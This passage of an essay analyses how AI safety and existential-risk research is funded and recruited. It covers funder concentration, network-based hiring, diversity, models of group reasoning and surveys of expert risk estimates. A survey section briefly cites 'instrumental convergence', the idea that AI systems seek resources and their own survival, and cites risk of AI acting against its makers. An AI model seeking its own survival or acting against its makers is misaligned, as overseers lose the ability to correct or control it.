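Employers give recommendations more weight when other evidence about a candidate is less informative. They used to treat a fellowship linked to effective altruism as a sign that a candidate shared their concerns and knew the basics. According to the interviewers, these fellowships have become a less clear sign as AI safety has become more separate from effective altruism, and no other sign has taken their place.

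Taking part in some of the field's discussion also depends on being known to people already in it. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. According to Transformer, new members must first win "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by publishing a lot of good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment research is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary machine learning conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

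Personal introductions also shaped the AI industry. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became the company's first investor.

### How many funders there really are

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A late-2025 essay in Transformer put Coefficient's grants to groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The essay, which criticizes the field's dependence on a few donors, discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's primary funder. That is mildly reassuring about how much criticism Coefficient will tolerate, but it also shows how hard it is to find a well-informed critic outside the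 network.

The $205 million now looks far too low. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, counts $324 million for 2025 alone under the same heading, partly because Coefficient keeps adding older grants to its public list. Manifund, a platform where people post proposals for donors to fund, is one of the smaller funders in its own bulletin. It says many of the numbers are best guesses from public information. The table gives the bulletin's figures for AI safety grants, in millions of dollars.

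| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No, only specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
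| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |

A list of thirteen funders makes the field's funding look more varied than it is. A better measure is the effective number of funders, N = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is one funder's share of the total. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties. N is 4 when four funders each provide a quarter of the money, but only about 1.06 when one provides 97% and the other three provide 1% each.

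In 2025 the eight funders with known, non-zero figures gave about $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72%. The effective number of funders, N, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It was about 1.85, so funding was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half. If Coefficient had stopped giving that year, the other seven would have had to give 3.6 times as much to make up the loss. Including a guess of $20 million for Astralis raises N only to about 2.0.

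The expected figures for 2026 give N ≈ 3.0, with Coefficient's share down to 54%. About half of the increase in N comes from the OpenAI Foundation, without which N would be about 2.4. The change is less certain than the 2025 figure because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. If, say, only $600 million of it went to AI, N would be about 4.3. Some money also appears twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot passes on part of the money. The table leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

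Some of the smaller funds share donors with the large one. SFF used to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but in its main 2026 round Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in July 2026. Regrouping the 2026 money by donor, as far as the published figures allow, lowers N only slightly, to about 2.9.

Two funds with the same donor can still disagree, since SFF has its own part-time recommenders and Coefficient its own staff. This matters to applicants. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 30% chance with each of three funders. If they judge it independently, its chance of getting at least one grant is 66% (1 − 0.7³). If they all follow the same advice, its chance is 30%, however many funders there are. Nobody has measured how closely the funders' decisions agree.

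The last column of the table matters most to applicants whom funders don't already know. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most of the proposals it receives. The 8% understates the money open to these applicants a little, because Coefficient also runs open calls for training programmes and events. In September 2026 it invited people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to over $200 million.

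### Why a funder's opinions matter so much here

Campos and Schiff point out that donors who want to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe can't tell whether their grants helped, even if nothing terrible happens. A funder of river restoration, by contrast, can check whether the fish came back. Donors trying to prevent catastrophes rely on their own view of which paths are dangerous, and when they disagree there is little evidence to settle the matter.

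Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics argue that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI would soon have raised the same sum elsewhere, and that the grant may have increased its attention to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

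The largest funder has a great deal of influence over which strategy a field follows when results can't correct a mistaken one. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to this work by 2023, which let it express its strategic preferences in areas from student training to academic research. Some people may have adjusted their own opinions to match the funder's. An adviser who ran career support for effective altruists said they had heard that organisers felt funders were pushing them to recruit more people into work on the long-term future, but added that these were impressions and might not reflect what the funders intended. The reviewers who tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper also feared what funders would think.

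The concentration is even more serious for risks other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86% of the money SFF gave that year went to AI and 7% to biological risks. The remaining 7%, roughly $2.4 million of about $34 million, had to cover every other cause. Manifund mentions a standing fund for nuclear weapons policy at only one of the thirteen funders, Longview. Nobody has compiled a similar list of funders for research on food after a catastrophe, so it isn't possible to compute N for that work.

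### From grantee to mentor to adviser

Donors decide which organisations exist, and people from those organisations go on to advise donors. Transformer reports that a close-knit group of donors connected with effective altruism funds much of the field's training, including MATS, where some fellows later become mentors, and ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment research.

The same pattern appears in grantmaking. In 2026 SFF's administrators asked outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Nine took part, and Manifund names four, including FAR.AI, a research non-profit that lists SFF as one of its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A group that had never been able to win a grant would probably not be on the panel, though the panel cannot approve or veto grants, and an organisation that does good work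 may well be a good judge of other people's work.

Some people also have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who founded the Tactical Opportunities Fund, is also on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The former head of that programme joined the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Such overlaps are normal in a small specialism, and most of these people presumably have their roles because they know the subject. They mean that the same few people may judge an applicant at funds that look separate.

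An organisation can depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, lists its large donations on its *Support Us* page. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from SFF, a ratio of fifty to one. FAR.AI lists more varied supporters. In 2025 they also included Schmidt Sciences, a university think tank and a fund set up by AI companies, although Manifund reports that this fund now seems to be winding down.

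METR shows how personal and financial ties can combine. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and its founder and several researchers came from the companies whose models it tests. It has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Christiano, who now works for the US government, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. Even so, an outsider who doubted METR's assessment of a model would struggle to find a qualified reviewer with no connection to anyone involved.

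### The Bay Area and London

People in the same place can check ideas over lunch and hear about jobs before they are advertised, which is a large advantage where personal connections dominate hiring. Transformer describes funders and researchers working in the same few buildings and, in some circles, living together and dating one another. It notes that academics often marry colleagues too. But academic couples are spread over thousands of universities, while much of the AI safety field is in Berkeley and San Francisco, 13 miles apart.

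Recent funding has mostly reinforced the field's geographic concentration. BlueDot, which now makes grants as well as running courses, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. All 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising at the start of November were also in San Francisco. Newcomers who can't work in the United States miss the conversations there that lead to referrals.

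A few funders are trying to spread the work geographically. Astralis supports organisations in Europe and Asia, including a hub in Singapore. The Berlin-based foundation behind the GTR fund has promised €50 million over three to seven years, with no geographic focus. Both are much smaller than Coefficient, and too new to show whether projects outside the two main centres can keep their staff.

### People who stop asking

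Figures on grants leave out people who never applied. The best evidence about those people comes from *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, by SJ Beard, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Suzy Levy, a diversity consultant. Beard and Levy surveyed people who identified with the field, from researchers to funders' staff, and interviewed some of them at length.

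Some interviewees struggled to get funding, and some were becoming unwilling to ask certain bodies for support. Beard and Levy warn that people on the margins may therefore lose money and contacts, or narrow the scope of their work. Interviewees thought this might be limiting the field's growth and creativity. Their full report, *Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, adds that few researchers felt confident dealing with such issues, and makes recommendations on funding, leadership and research culture.

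A funder could hardly detect this kind of withdrawal from its own records. Suppose a fund receives 40 applications a year from disabled researchers and accepts 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else. If half of these researchers stop applying, the fund makes two such grants a year instead of four, but an audit would still show equal success rates.

The study can't show how common the experience is. CSER describes about a dozen interviews, some with its own staff. In its invitation, *New Survey into Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies* (2022), CSER asked five optional questions and sought responses from people who felt excluded or marginalised, as well as from members and interested observers. Respondents could volunteer for an interview on the same form. People with a grievance had more reason to take part than people without one, although those who had been driven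 out might never have seen the invitation. Beard also belongs to the community under study.

Small sets of interviews are much better at finding a problem than at measuring how common it is. If one person in five had stopped asking some funder for money, a random dozen would have a 93% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.8¹²), but the same dozen could hardly distinguish one in five from two in five. The dozen in this study were not chosen at random. A funder could get a better estimate cheaply by asking the people who attend its events, including those who have never applied, whether they had considered applying and what stopped them.

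### Picturing someone in the job

People have to imagine someone doing a job before they can recommend them for it. Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, argue that people often fail to imagine disabled people this way. Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, visited a school theatre class where students improvised scenes about being in a house fire with a blind companion. In every scene the blind character was rescued. But in a real fire the lights may fail and smoke stings the eyes, so someone used to moving around without sight might be the best person to lead the way out.

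Wells-Jensen and Beard see the same assumption in work on global risk, where disabled people usually appear as a vulnerable group to protect. One of their counterexamples is forecasting skill. Good forecasters tend to be open-minded and to accept the role of chance, and Wells-Jensen and Beard suspect that these traits are common among people who live in a world not designed for them, though they know of no study that has tested this. They also think disabled people could contribute to bioethics, where some writers on the future treat impairments mainly as defects to remove.

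Their strongest argument for work on catastrophes is that many of the survivors would be injured. By one rule of thumb, a natural disaster injures about three people for every one it kills, and conflicts are often assumed to injure nine. At those ratios, a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would injure between a third of the survivors and all of them, though the real ratios vary a great deal. After anything like this, injured people would have to do much of the rebuilding, and planners would need to know how to make that possible.

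There is very little evidence about disabled people already in the field. The only figures Wells-Jensen and Beard had found came from a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, which many existential risk researchers follow. It found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. But blog readers are a poor stand-in for researchers, and the survey gives no figures for people who use wheelchairs or are deaf. Beard, who is neurodivergent and legally blind, reports that this has brought many challenges but has also made them a more creative partner.

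### The case for close networks

Researchers in close networks can share a draft the day they finish it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Standard review in computer science also suffers because overworked reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT.

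Assessing acquaintances also takes much less time than assessing strangers, as Alex Altair found when he was recruiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small team has 60 hours to fill a post. It needs one hour to assess each of 20 acquaintances and six hours for each stranger, and the two groups are equally able. If the team assesses only strangers, it gets through ten, and the best of them is on average better than 91% of all candidates. If it starts with the acquaintances, it also has time for six strangers, and the best of those 26 people is on average better than 96%.

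So the team is right to start with its acquaintances. But every organisation spends six hours assessing each stranger, even when others have already assessed the same person. If organisations shared what they had learned and each stranger took only two hours, the team could see 20 acquaintances and 20 strangers, and half of its chance of finding the best person would come from strangers instead of a quarter. The calculation assumes that assessors judge friends and strangers equally well, which favours the network.

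The oldest defence of these donors is that they funded the field when hardly anyone else would. American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, and most academics regarded it as fringe. As Campos and Schiff explain, the field had no degrees or established programmes, so funders had to choose people who lacked the usual signs of credibility. They relied on personal knowledge instead, which let in people without doctorates whom a university would have rejected. Replacing networks with formal qualifications could exclude such people.

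But the defence is weaker now that the field expects around $1.85 billion in a year. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has one employee and exists to fill urgent gaps, can hardly search the world for talent, but an organisation with 217 staff can search more widely. Public trust also suffers. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That confidence rests partly on slow procedures such as independent review, which much of AI safety has given up.

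### More funders

The obvious remedy is more donors. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that giving was rising sharply, but that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. It added that public interest in AI had not yet brought in many new philanthropists. The GTR fund has arrived since then.

New donors aren't necessarily independent. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the second-largest funder of 2026 has a financial interest in one of the companies that the field is supposed to check. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October that it would by default donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants would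 not depend on the value of those shares. These rules are sensible, but they cover only financial interests, not friendships.

Government funding could widen the pool further. A programme run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers universities about $1.5 million a year per project for work on subjects such as interpretability. Only American universities can apply, but they don't need to know a philanthropist to get the money.

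### Open calls

Open calls would go a little way towards what the signatories of the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* wanted, because they let more people apply for money. For years, the main place to apply for people the funders didn't know was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made 100 to 200 mostly small grants a year. The public record shows only 20 grants from the fund in 2025, worth $1.2 million, compared with $409 million from Coefficient that year. The fund closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund took its place. BlueDot has become the main source of small grants, with 1,276 worth $9.15 million by November, nearly all made in 2026. Its short form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants hear back in five days on average. Applying to BlueDot is easy, but it still depends on heavy support from Coefficient, the largest funder.

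Other calls are far more competitive. In the summer of 2026, a new scheme, grantmaking.ai, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications (less than 6%). When most applicants fail, the time they spend applying can be worth more than the grants. Lightcone Commons reduces this waste by importing applications already made to other schemes, so that one application can reach several donors.

SFF has gone furthest in spreading decision-making power. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. But the main round in 2026 went badly, and the head of the company that runs the round published an account of confusion, delays and backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended never went forward. In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher over public statements it found objectionable. A donor is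 entitled to do that, but with only two or three effective funders, an applicant who offends one has few others to try.

### Blind assessment and lotteries

Blind assessment, in which reviewers don't see who applied, would remove the advantage of being known to reviewers at that stage. The partly blind review at MATS made little difference to its results by gender. MATS applicants still name referees and learn of the programme through friends, so blind review leaves most of the network's effects in place. In a small field, reviewers will often guess who wrote a proposal, and a funder giving someone $5 million has good reasons to want to know who they are. Blind assessment suits short work tests and small grants, where the work itself is most of the evidence.

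Funders can go further and use a lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has allocated some exploratory grants this way. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications. If the fund had drawn 33 winners from those 91, each applicant would have had a 36% chance, whether or not anyone at the fund had heard of them. The lottery would have led to worse choices if the reviewers could tell the best third from the others, but MATS's limited success in predicting how its fellows would do suggests that they could do so only roughly.

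A lottery would not help someone, such as a public health official or a nuclear inspector, whom reviewers reject at the first stage because they can't interpret her career. It also wouldn't suit the grants that make up most of the money. But a funder could try one cheaply on a fund of one or two million dollars and follow both the applicants who won the draw and those who lost. Since only chance would separate the two groups, a few years of results would show how much a small grant changes a newcomer's career, which none of the thirteen funders can currently say.

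## Whether a more varied field would reach better conclusions

Choosing people through a small network can be unfair to those outside it, and critics of the field think it also leads to worse research. These claims are separate, because a field could recruit very unfairly and still be right about pandemics. People who would die in a catastrophe also arguably deserve a say in how researchers rank the dangers, even if their views never changed the ranking. Unlike these arguments from fairness and legitimacy, the claim about research quality needs evidence about accuracy, and the evidence supports it better for some kinds of work than for others.

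### What shared errors cost

Suppose a government asks 100 specialists how likely an engineered pandemic is in the next ten years and averages their answers. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average is about ten times as accurate as a typical answer. But if the specialists all rely on the same few reports, they will share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

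Statisticians measure this with ρ, the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

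m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table shows m for three panel sizes. The largest, 1,100, is the usual estimate of how many people worked on AI safety in 2025.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges there are. At a correlation of 0.3, adding a thousand people to a panel of 100 adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of one independent judge. Bringing in people who make different mistakes raises m much more. If errors correlate at 0.3 between specialists with the same background and at 0.05 between specialists with different backgrounds, replacing half of the 100 with people from a second background raises m from 3.3 to 5.5. Replacing only ten of them raises it to 3.8.

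The new people also have to be nearly as good as those they replace. If their typical error is 50% larger, the half-and-half panel is worth only about 3.4 of the original judges, which is hardly an improvement. The formula also gives no extra weight to any particular kind of variety. A man and a woman who trained in the same laboratory may make the same mistakes, while a male virologist and a male prison governor from the same town may make different ones.

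Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between researchers' errors, in existential risk research. Measuring it requires questions whose answers eventually become known, which rules out questions about human extinction. Researchers could measure it on short-term questions, such as how many countries will restrict food exports next year, but their errors on those might correlate less than their errors about the end of civilisation, where they all rely on the same small literature.

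### Teams that search for an answer

The formula is about estimating a number, but much research is a search for something, such as a food that grows without sunlight or a flaw in a safety test. The best-known argument that variety helps with this comes from Hong and Page (2004), who claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a pool of capable people beats a team of the best individuals. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, by diversity they meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, not necessarily in race, gender or age. Others have used the result more freely. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, list a brief to the US Supreme Court and a diversity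 requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, among the places where people have cited it.

In Hong and Page's computer model, the possible answers to a question lie on a loop of 2,000 points, and each point has a random height that represents how good the answer is. Each problem solver follows a rule made up of three step lengths. A solver with the rule (12, 4, 5) looks 12 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5, and keeps cycling until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. In a team, each member starts where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve the answer.

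Grim and colleagues reran this model on 1,000 random landscapes, with step lengths from 1 to 12. Teams of the nine best individuals reached an average height of 92.5 out of 100, and teams of nine random individuals reached 94.8. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best individuals usually lost because they were too alike. On one landscape, the nine best used only five different step lengths, so where one got stuck, the others usually did too. Nine random individuals would use about eleven of the twelve lengths on average.

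Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- From any point other than the best answer, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- Solvers take turns and never move to a worse answer, and a second copy of the same solver adds nothing.

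According to Hong and Page's theorem, for large enough numbers, a team drawn at random from the pool beats an equally large team made up of the best individuals in a much bigger random draw. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, shows that this result is nearly trivial. If the pool has six solvers, one for each face of a die, fifty throws almost certainly include every face, since the chance of missing any is below 0.1%. A random team of fifty therefore almost certainly contains all six solvers. Ten thousand throws almost certainly include the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best" team is fifty copies of one solver. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers working together with one working alone, on a task that the whole group always completes and no single solver completes reliably. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated,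 because it needs the further condition that no two answers have the same value.

The simulation is harder to dismiss. Thompson reproduced its result but denied that diversity caused it. The teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random team. That measure may partly explain this, since it counts the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones.

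Grim and colleagues raise an objection that is more relevant to a research field. On a completely random landscape, skill at one problem doesn't help with the next. The step lengths 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best rules on one landscape and in none of the best rules on the next two, so the best solvers were just lucky. Grim and colleagues then made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights. Solvers who did well on one problem now did well on similar ones, as experts do, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams.

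Other studies of the model are at least as sceptical. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that its replication of the Hong and Page models gives no reliable evidence of when. According to *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), ability can beat diversity even if the able solvers are fairly similar.

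Whether any of this favours a more varied field depends on how well skill carries over from one problem to the next. Someone good at finding which part of a language model produces an answer will probably be good at the next such problem, so an interpretability team should mostly hire the best interpretability researchers. Nobody has a record of success at working out how a fertiliser shortage would interact with a pandemic, so a team that included an agronomist, a port manager and an epidemiologist would be a reasonable bet. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* similarly summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more when groups estimate a quantity, and individual ability matters more when the problem is technical and difficult.

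### When everybody hears the same news

A field can recruit varied people and still lose its variety, because researchers read one another's results and come to agree. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. The model can be described as a group of doctors choosing between an old drug that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for 50.1%, without knowing which is better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In each round she gives the drug she prefers to 1,000 patients, then uses Bayes' rule to update her confidence from her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one again, so the mistake becomes permanent.

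That can easily happen, because the difference between the drugs is so small. In about 46% of batches, the better drug will cure fewer than half of the 1,000 patients. If all the doctors see all the results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to give up on the new drug. If each doctor hears only from her two neighbours in a circle, some are likely to keep testing the new drug long enough to discover that it is better. In Zollman's simulations, groups that communicated less were more likely to reach the truth, but took longer. Currie mentions the result as one way for cautious individuals to form a community that explores widely.

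The effect depends heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each. With six doctors and batches of 1,000 patients, the circle's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients. It disappeared at 53%, where the new drug would look worse than the old one in only about 3% of batches. The advantage was larger with smaller batches and smaller groups. Limited communication helps only when learning is very hard, and a community can seldom tell whether its problem is that hard. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against telling researchers to talk less, and say there are better ways to encourage exploration.

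They found that another of Zollman's results also holds across models: a community benefits if its members disagree for a while. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, argues that disagreement can last long enough either because scientists have limited information or because they start with extreme beliefs. If both are true, the disagreement may last forever, and the community may never settle on the better option. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that mechanisms that keep scientists from agreeing too early can do harm by delaying the adoption of a successful theory.

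Existential risk research has few researchers and little data, so it looks more like Zollman's difficult case than like a trial of a drug with a large effect. But his doctors get some evidence in every round, while someone choosing between two strategies for preventing an AI catastrophe gets almost none. Without evidence, two isolated groups will not find the truth any more often than one connected group. The model fits better where researchers do get results, for instance when testing which crops produce the most food in cold, dim conditions. A funder could keep a few teams working on an unpopular crop for several more years while everyone continued to share their results.

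### Evidence from real teams and real scientists

Unlike simulated solvers, real people misunderstand and dislike one another, and *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that studies of real groups have found both good and bad effects of diversity. The largest recent meta-analysis of such studies, published by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues in 2024, pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. Teams with more variety in demographic traits, job-related background or ways of thinking performed slightly better on average, but the average correlation with performance was below 0.1 for each type of variety.

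"Diverse teams perform better" is an accurate summary of this finding, but the size of the effect matters more than its direction. A correlation of 0.1 means that diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance. If both are normally distributed, a team of above-average diversity has about a 53% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. This is also evidence against the claim that mixed teams usually do badly. Wallrich and colleagues found somewhat more positive correlations for complex or creative tasks, which is encouraging for research.

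These findings are about people who work closely together. A varied team may gain ideas but lose time to misunderstandings, which would leave a small net effect. Members of a field can mostly work apart and compare conclusions later, so they may benefit more from making different errors and lose less time to misunderstandings. This is plausible but hard to test, because there are very few whole fields to compare.

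The best evidence on individual scientists concerns the novelty of their ideas. In "The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science" (2020), Bas Hofstra and colleagues examined the dissertations of about 1.2 million people who received US doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted an idea as novel if it linked two scientific concepts for the first time, and measured its uptake by how often later dissertations used the same link. Students from groups under-represented in their discipline introduced new links at a higher rate than majority students, but later dissertations used those links less often. Under-represented students were also less likely to get academic careers than majority students whose ideas had similar influence.

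A new link between concepts may be a bad idea, so more novel work is not necessarily more accurate, and differences in the quality of the ideas could explain part of the difference in uptake. Quality is a weaker explanation for the difference in careers, because the comparison was between people whose ideas had been taken up to a similar extent. If the same pattern holds in existential risk research, recruiting more widely would bring in more new ideas, but the field would waste some of them unless established researchers also read and built on unfamiliar work.

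### How much the field agrees

Variety in recruitment matters less if a field already contains a wide range of opinions. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, by Berg and colleagues, also asked respondents for their own views and their guess at the community's views. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They expected others to see safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, though most thought the two could go together. They also overestimated by about two and a half times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic or an ability to collaborate.

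The members therefore agreed less on some questions than they supposed. People who wrongly think they are in a minority may keep quiet, which leads others to believe the consensus is real. The researchers' own forecasts date from spring 2024 and have probably changed a good deal, but the gap between what people think and what they assume others think could easily persist.

On other questions, the researchers agreed and knew it. They ranked tests of AI systems and interpretability as the most promising research, put theoretical work near the bottom, and predicted this ranking accurately. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches, and more than 55% wanted alignment to be more multidisciplinary. Some commented that the community was small and insular, and that a few thought leaders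 had too much influence. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour tests and interpretability partly because these bring quick, measurable and prestigious results. AE Studio has an interest in this conclusion, since it pursues neglected approaches.

Some evidence suggests that recruiting more women would widen the range of opinion. In the AE Studio survey, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject like computer science or physics. They were more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary. But the sample included no more than about 20 women. Men and women also differed in their research interests among 719 people who applied to two MATS programmes in 2024 and 2025 and gave their gender. Mechanistic interpretability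 leaned most heavily towards men and AI governance towards women. Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with one another and with people, also attracted relatively more women.

These differences could come from what the applicants had studied. Software engineering and physics are about 80% male, while the humanities are about 60% female. If field of study does explain the differences, recruiting more political scientists of either gender would have much the same effect as recruiting more women, and a women's scheme aimed only at physicists might change the field's interests very little. The MATS data also can't show whether men and women make different errors, because an interest in governance is not an opinion about how likely a catastrophe is.

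### Worried people are the ones who join

The field's members might agree about the danger because they have all studied it, or because people who don't think it serious rarely join. Imagine 10,000 people who read about a possible catastrophe. Of these, 7,000 put its probability at 1%, 2,000 at 10% and 1,000 at 30%, so the average is 5.7%. Suppose one in 1,000 of the least worried group, one in 100 of the middle group and one in 20 of the most worried group take jobs in the field. The field has 77 members, and their average estimate is about 22%. Their average would be higher even if they had learned nothing after joining that the others don't know.

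The same pattern appears in philosophy, where most philosophers of religion believe in God and most other philosophers do not. In AI, surveys of the people closest to the safety community have produced higher estimates of risk than surveys of machine learning researchers in general. In early 2021, 91% of respondents who worked on long-term AI topics at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems acting against their makers' intentions would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. In mid-2022, 48% of respondents who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The gap between the two groups is uncertain because the questions were different and only about 17% of the conference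 researchers replied. Even the conference respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Selection is probably not the whole explanation, since people who spend years on a subject should know more about it. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts. They might become more worried if they read more, or they might have read little because the first few arguments seemed weak.

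Some machine learning researchers may also give little weight to abstract arguments about systems that don't exist yet, even when they know those arguments well. Recruiting more of these researchers would bring the field different standards of evidence as well as different estimates of risk. This could improve the field's judgement about existing systems, but these researchers might be slow to recognise a danger that has no precedent.

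Debate between the two sides has not settled much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, spent months debating various threats to humanity. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.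 They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, for which the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

Mixing the two groups therefore gives a policymaker a wider range of answers, but not necessarily a better answer. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.5%. A government would have reason to act on either number, but the choice of averaging method changes the estimate more than sixfold. The range is still useful because someone who consulted only one group would probably be far too confident.

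### Scheming models and signing chimpanzees

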